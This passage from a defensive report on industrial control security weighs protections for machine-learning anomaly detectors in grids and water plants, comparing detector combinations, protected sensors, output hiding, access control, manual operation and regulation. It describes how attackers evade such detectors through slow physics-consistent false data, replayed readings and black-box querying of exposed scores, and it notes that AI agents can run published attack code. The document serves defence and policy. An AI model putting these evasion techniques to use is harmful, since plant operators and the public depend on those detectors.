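Two detectors that use different stretches of time may not miss the same attacks. Ghosh and colleagues recommend combining such detectors, partly because of the one failed transfer in their benchmark. That evidence is weak, because the transfer counted as a failure might have hidden every attack.

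Hoque and colleagues offer a better test. They combined a detector of sudden change with one that learns the usual pattern of the whole grid and measures how far the current state is from it. The first adapts to a slow drift, but the second's measurement doesn't depend on how slowly the false state arrived. The attacker gradually shifted one voltage angle, a quantity that helps determine where power flows, and kept all the readings consistent with the physics. The table shows the percentage of 50 attacks that each detector caught.

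| Shift per step | Change detector, 14 points | Pattern detector, 14 points | Change detector, 118 points | Pattern detector, 118 points | Combined, 118 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% | 40% |

At the slowest rate on the larger grid, the combination did slightly worse than the pattern detector alone. Each detector adds its own false alarms, so both have to be less sensitive to keep the total down. But each test on that grid lasted only 40 steps, so a drift of 0.02° per step added up to at most 0.8°. A longer attack would do more harm, but would also give the pattern detector more to find.

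The researchers aimed for false alarms in 5% of normal sequences. With sequences of 40 steps, that is roughly one false alarm every 800 steps, or about two a day if each step takes a minute.

An attacker who knows about the pattern detector wouldn't shift a single angle, because such a shift is hard to hide. Hoque and colleagues calculate that, on average, 88% of it (measured by its squared size) falls outside the usual pattern. But an attacker who coordinated false readings at many points could imitate a normal pattern, and the figures in the table don't cover that case. The detector passes a test against slow attackers, but it still needs to be tested against an attacker who has studied it.

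Defences that rely on variety alone have a poor record in other fields. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including one based on a diverse group of models and another that checked consistency over time.

### Sensors the attacker can't reach

If the first meter in the branching pipe has its own cable to the detector, the attacker can't change its reading of 10, so any false readings for the branches must still add up to 10, as 8 and 2 do. If the attacker can't change one of the branch readings either, any false reading for the other will make the total wrong.

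The attacker has one way to falsify readings consistently for each quantity that can vary freely, and each well-placed protected sensor removes one. The larger grid in the tests by Hoque and colleagues has 700 measurements and 235 such quantities, so ruling out every consistent falsification would take at least 235 protected measurements. Protecting that many would require a lot of cable, so a plant would normally protect only the few readings that matter most, such as the level in a tank that must not overflow.

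A few independent sensors can stop a simple attacker, but a few placed at random may not stop a skilled one, because their location matters. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reports that replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the monitored signals. However, the better-informed attacker in the SWaT experiments by Zizzo and colleagues usually needed only a few sensors.

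Redundant sensors have to be independent. If two level sensors report through the same PLC, an intruder in that PLC controls both readings. Even a separate cable doesn't protect a sensor from physical tampering, or from a fault that nobody notices until the two sensors disagree.

This defence works even against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, because knowing the detector doesn't give the attacker access to the sensor. It depends less on secrecy or the model's performance than the other defences here.

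### Giving away less

NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If a detector classifies one input a second, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. If half of them raised an alarm, the control room would receive about 500 alarms, so an attacker who queries a live detector to learn about it risks being noticed.

The risk is greater where an intruder can query the detector unnoticed, such as through a forgotten test interface or a copy on an engineer's laptop. Protecting detailed scores matters even more than protecting alarms. In the tank example, three readings close to normal, each with its exact score, would reveal the level the detector expects without setting off an alarm. An attacker who sees only whether an alarm goes off has to cross the limit to find it. A plant can keep scores off the control network and send alarms out over a one-way connection.

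Hiding a detector's output leaves its weaknesses in place, and an attacker can still learn them from recorded normal data. It also makes alarms harder for operators to judge, because they need to know why an alarm sounded. Limiting feedback makes sense as a way to delay attackers, as long as the plant's staff don't mistake it for robustness.

### Strengthen the model or keep intruders out?

Suppose 20 intruders a year reach the control networks of a group of plants and try to evade the detectors. If the detectors catch a quarter of them, 15 go unnoticed. If better training raises the share caught to half, 10 go unnoticed. If stronger passwords and better network separation instead halve the number who get in, seven or eight go unnoticed. Doing both reduces the number to five. The detection rates resemble those that Hoque and colleagues found for single snapshots of a grid, and the other numbers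 are invented.

Keeping people out also stops intruders who ignore the detector, including, as far as anyone knows, all those who have damaged plants so far. And it protects the historian, from which an attacker would learn how to evade the model. For most plants, it is therefore the better first investment.

Network separation keeps a break-in to office IT from leading straight to the controllers, but it works badly without strong authentication. The AI models in Booz Allen's test relied heavily on default passwords, and the Monterrey intruder needed only one correct guess to get into the industrial gateway. If the gateway had also required a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, the correct guess alone would not have been enough.

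Monitoring inside the control network can catch attacks that get through. Hoque and colleagues tested this on real traffic in a protocol that grid equipment uses. Their detector used only which messages passed and when, not the values inside them. It flagged 98% of time windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. It flagged between 11% and 35% of windows in which an attacker changed values but left the traffic otherwise looking normal. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, which the researchers consider too many for a control room.

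Network monitoring and process monitoring cover different attacks, and a better model can't make up for missing data. In the simulated grid, a detector using both kinds of data caught all the disrupted traffic and all the crude false values, but it couldn't detect false values that were consistent with the physics. Attackers can also fool network monitors directly, as *FASER-IN* showed with a common rule-based product.

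The last resort is to run the plant by hand. This doesn't rely on a model that an attacker could evade, but operators need gauges they can read without the network, valves they can turn by hand, and practice in using both. One survey reportedly found that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Without the survey's sample and exact question, that figure is only a rough indication. It is plausible, since plants have spent decades automating these jobs and some processes change too fast for anyone to control by hand.

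The model's robustness still matters after the passwords and firewalls have failed, but a float switch or an operator with a paper log may then help more than a few extra percentage points of recall.

### What official guidance and law ask

NIST's taxonomy, a reference work with no legal force, states that the defences that have held up best all reduce accuracy or require more computing time. One of them, formal verification, uses mathematical proof to check how a model behaves over a whole range of inputs, which takes a great deal of computation.

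In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies ask owners to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a failsafe. The failsafe matters most here because it limits the damage even when an attacker has fooled the model.

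The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An independent body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The robot standards described earlier cover much of the technical detail.

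The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so the strict rules could cover a model that controls water pressure but not the detector that protects it from attacks.

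The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure, so a plant owner should check the current text before relying on the original date.

The law requires protection but doesn't specify how hard testers must try to break it. A supplier could therefore comply by running a test like the one Anthi and colleagues ran. A buyer who wants a stricter test can require in the contract that an outside team get full knowledge of the detector, design its own attack, and report the detector's recall and false alarms before and after the attack.

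### Should robustness tests be public?

Publishing a robustness test shows attackers which detectors fail and sometimes gives them the software to make them fail. Ghosh and colleagues released their benchmark's code, and Hoque and colleagues released theirs.

This gives an attacker limited help. The benchmark has to query the detector repeatedly, which the plant's engineers can do but an intruder rarely can. The easiest evasions, such as replaying old readings, don't require anyone else's code. A weakness found on SWaT also doesn't reveal the threshold or training data of a detector in a real waterworks.

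Defenders gain a good deal from published tests. Without one, a buyer might have chosen the nearly perfect convolutional network that CorrShift fooled completely. Publication also lets others correct mistakes. Mustafa and colleagues reported 95% accuracy on SWaT, but that figure looks quite different next to the counts in the same paper.

AI models weaken the case for releasing everything. The agent that Carlini and colleagues tested did far better on tidy code than on typical research code, so well-organised attack software could save a malicious user much of the work. Plants are also slow to respond. A weakness in a learned model may have no quick fix, and the details will stay useful to attackers until someone retrains or replaces the model.

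Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and offered them code or examples for checking the results. All but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. The researchers then released their code. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding such findings would be more dangerous than publishing them, because people would go on trusting defences that don't work.

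That argument is convincing for tests on public data, because industrial detectors have had too little hostile testing and secrecy mostly protects the reputation of weak ones. If the flaw is in a product that plants already use, the maker and its customers should hear about it well before the details come out. Retraining may not fix the flaw, so they need time to install a safeguard that works without the model, such as an independent level switch.
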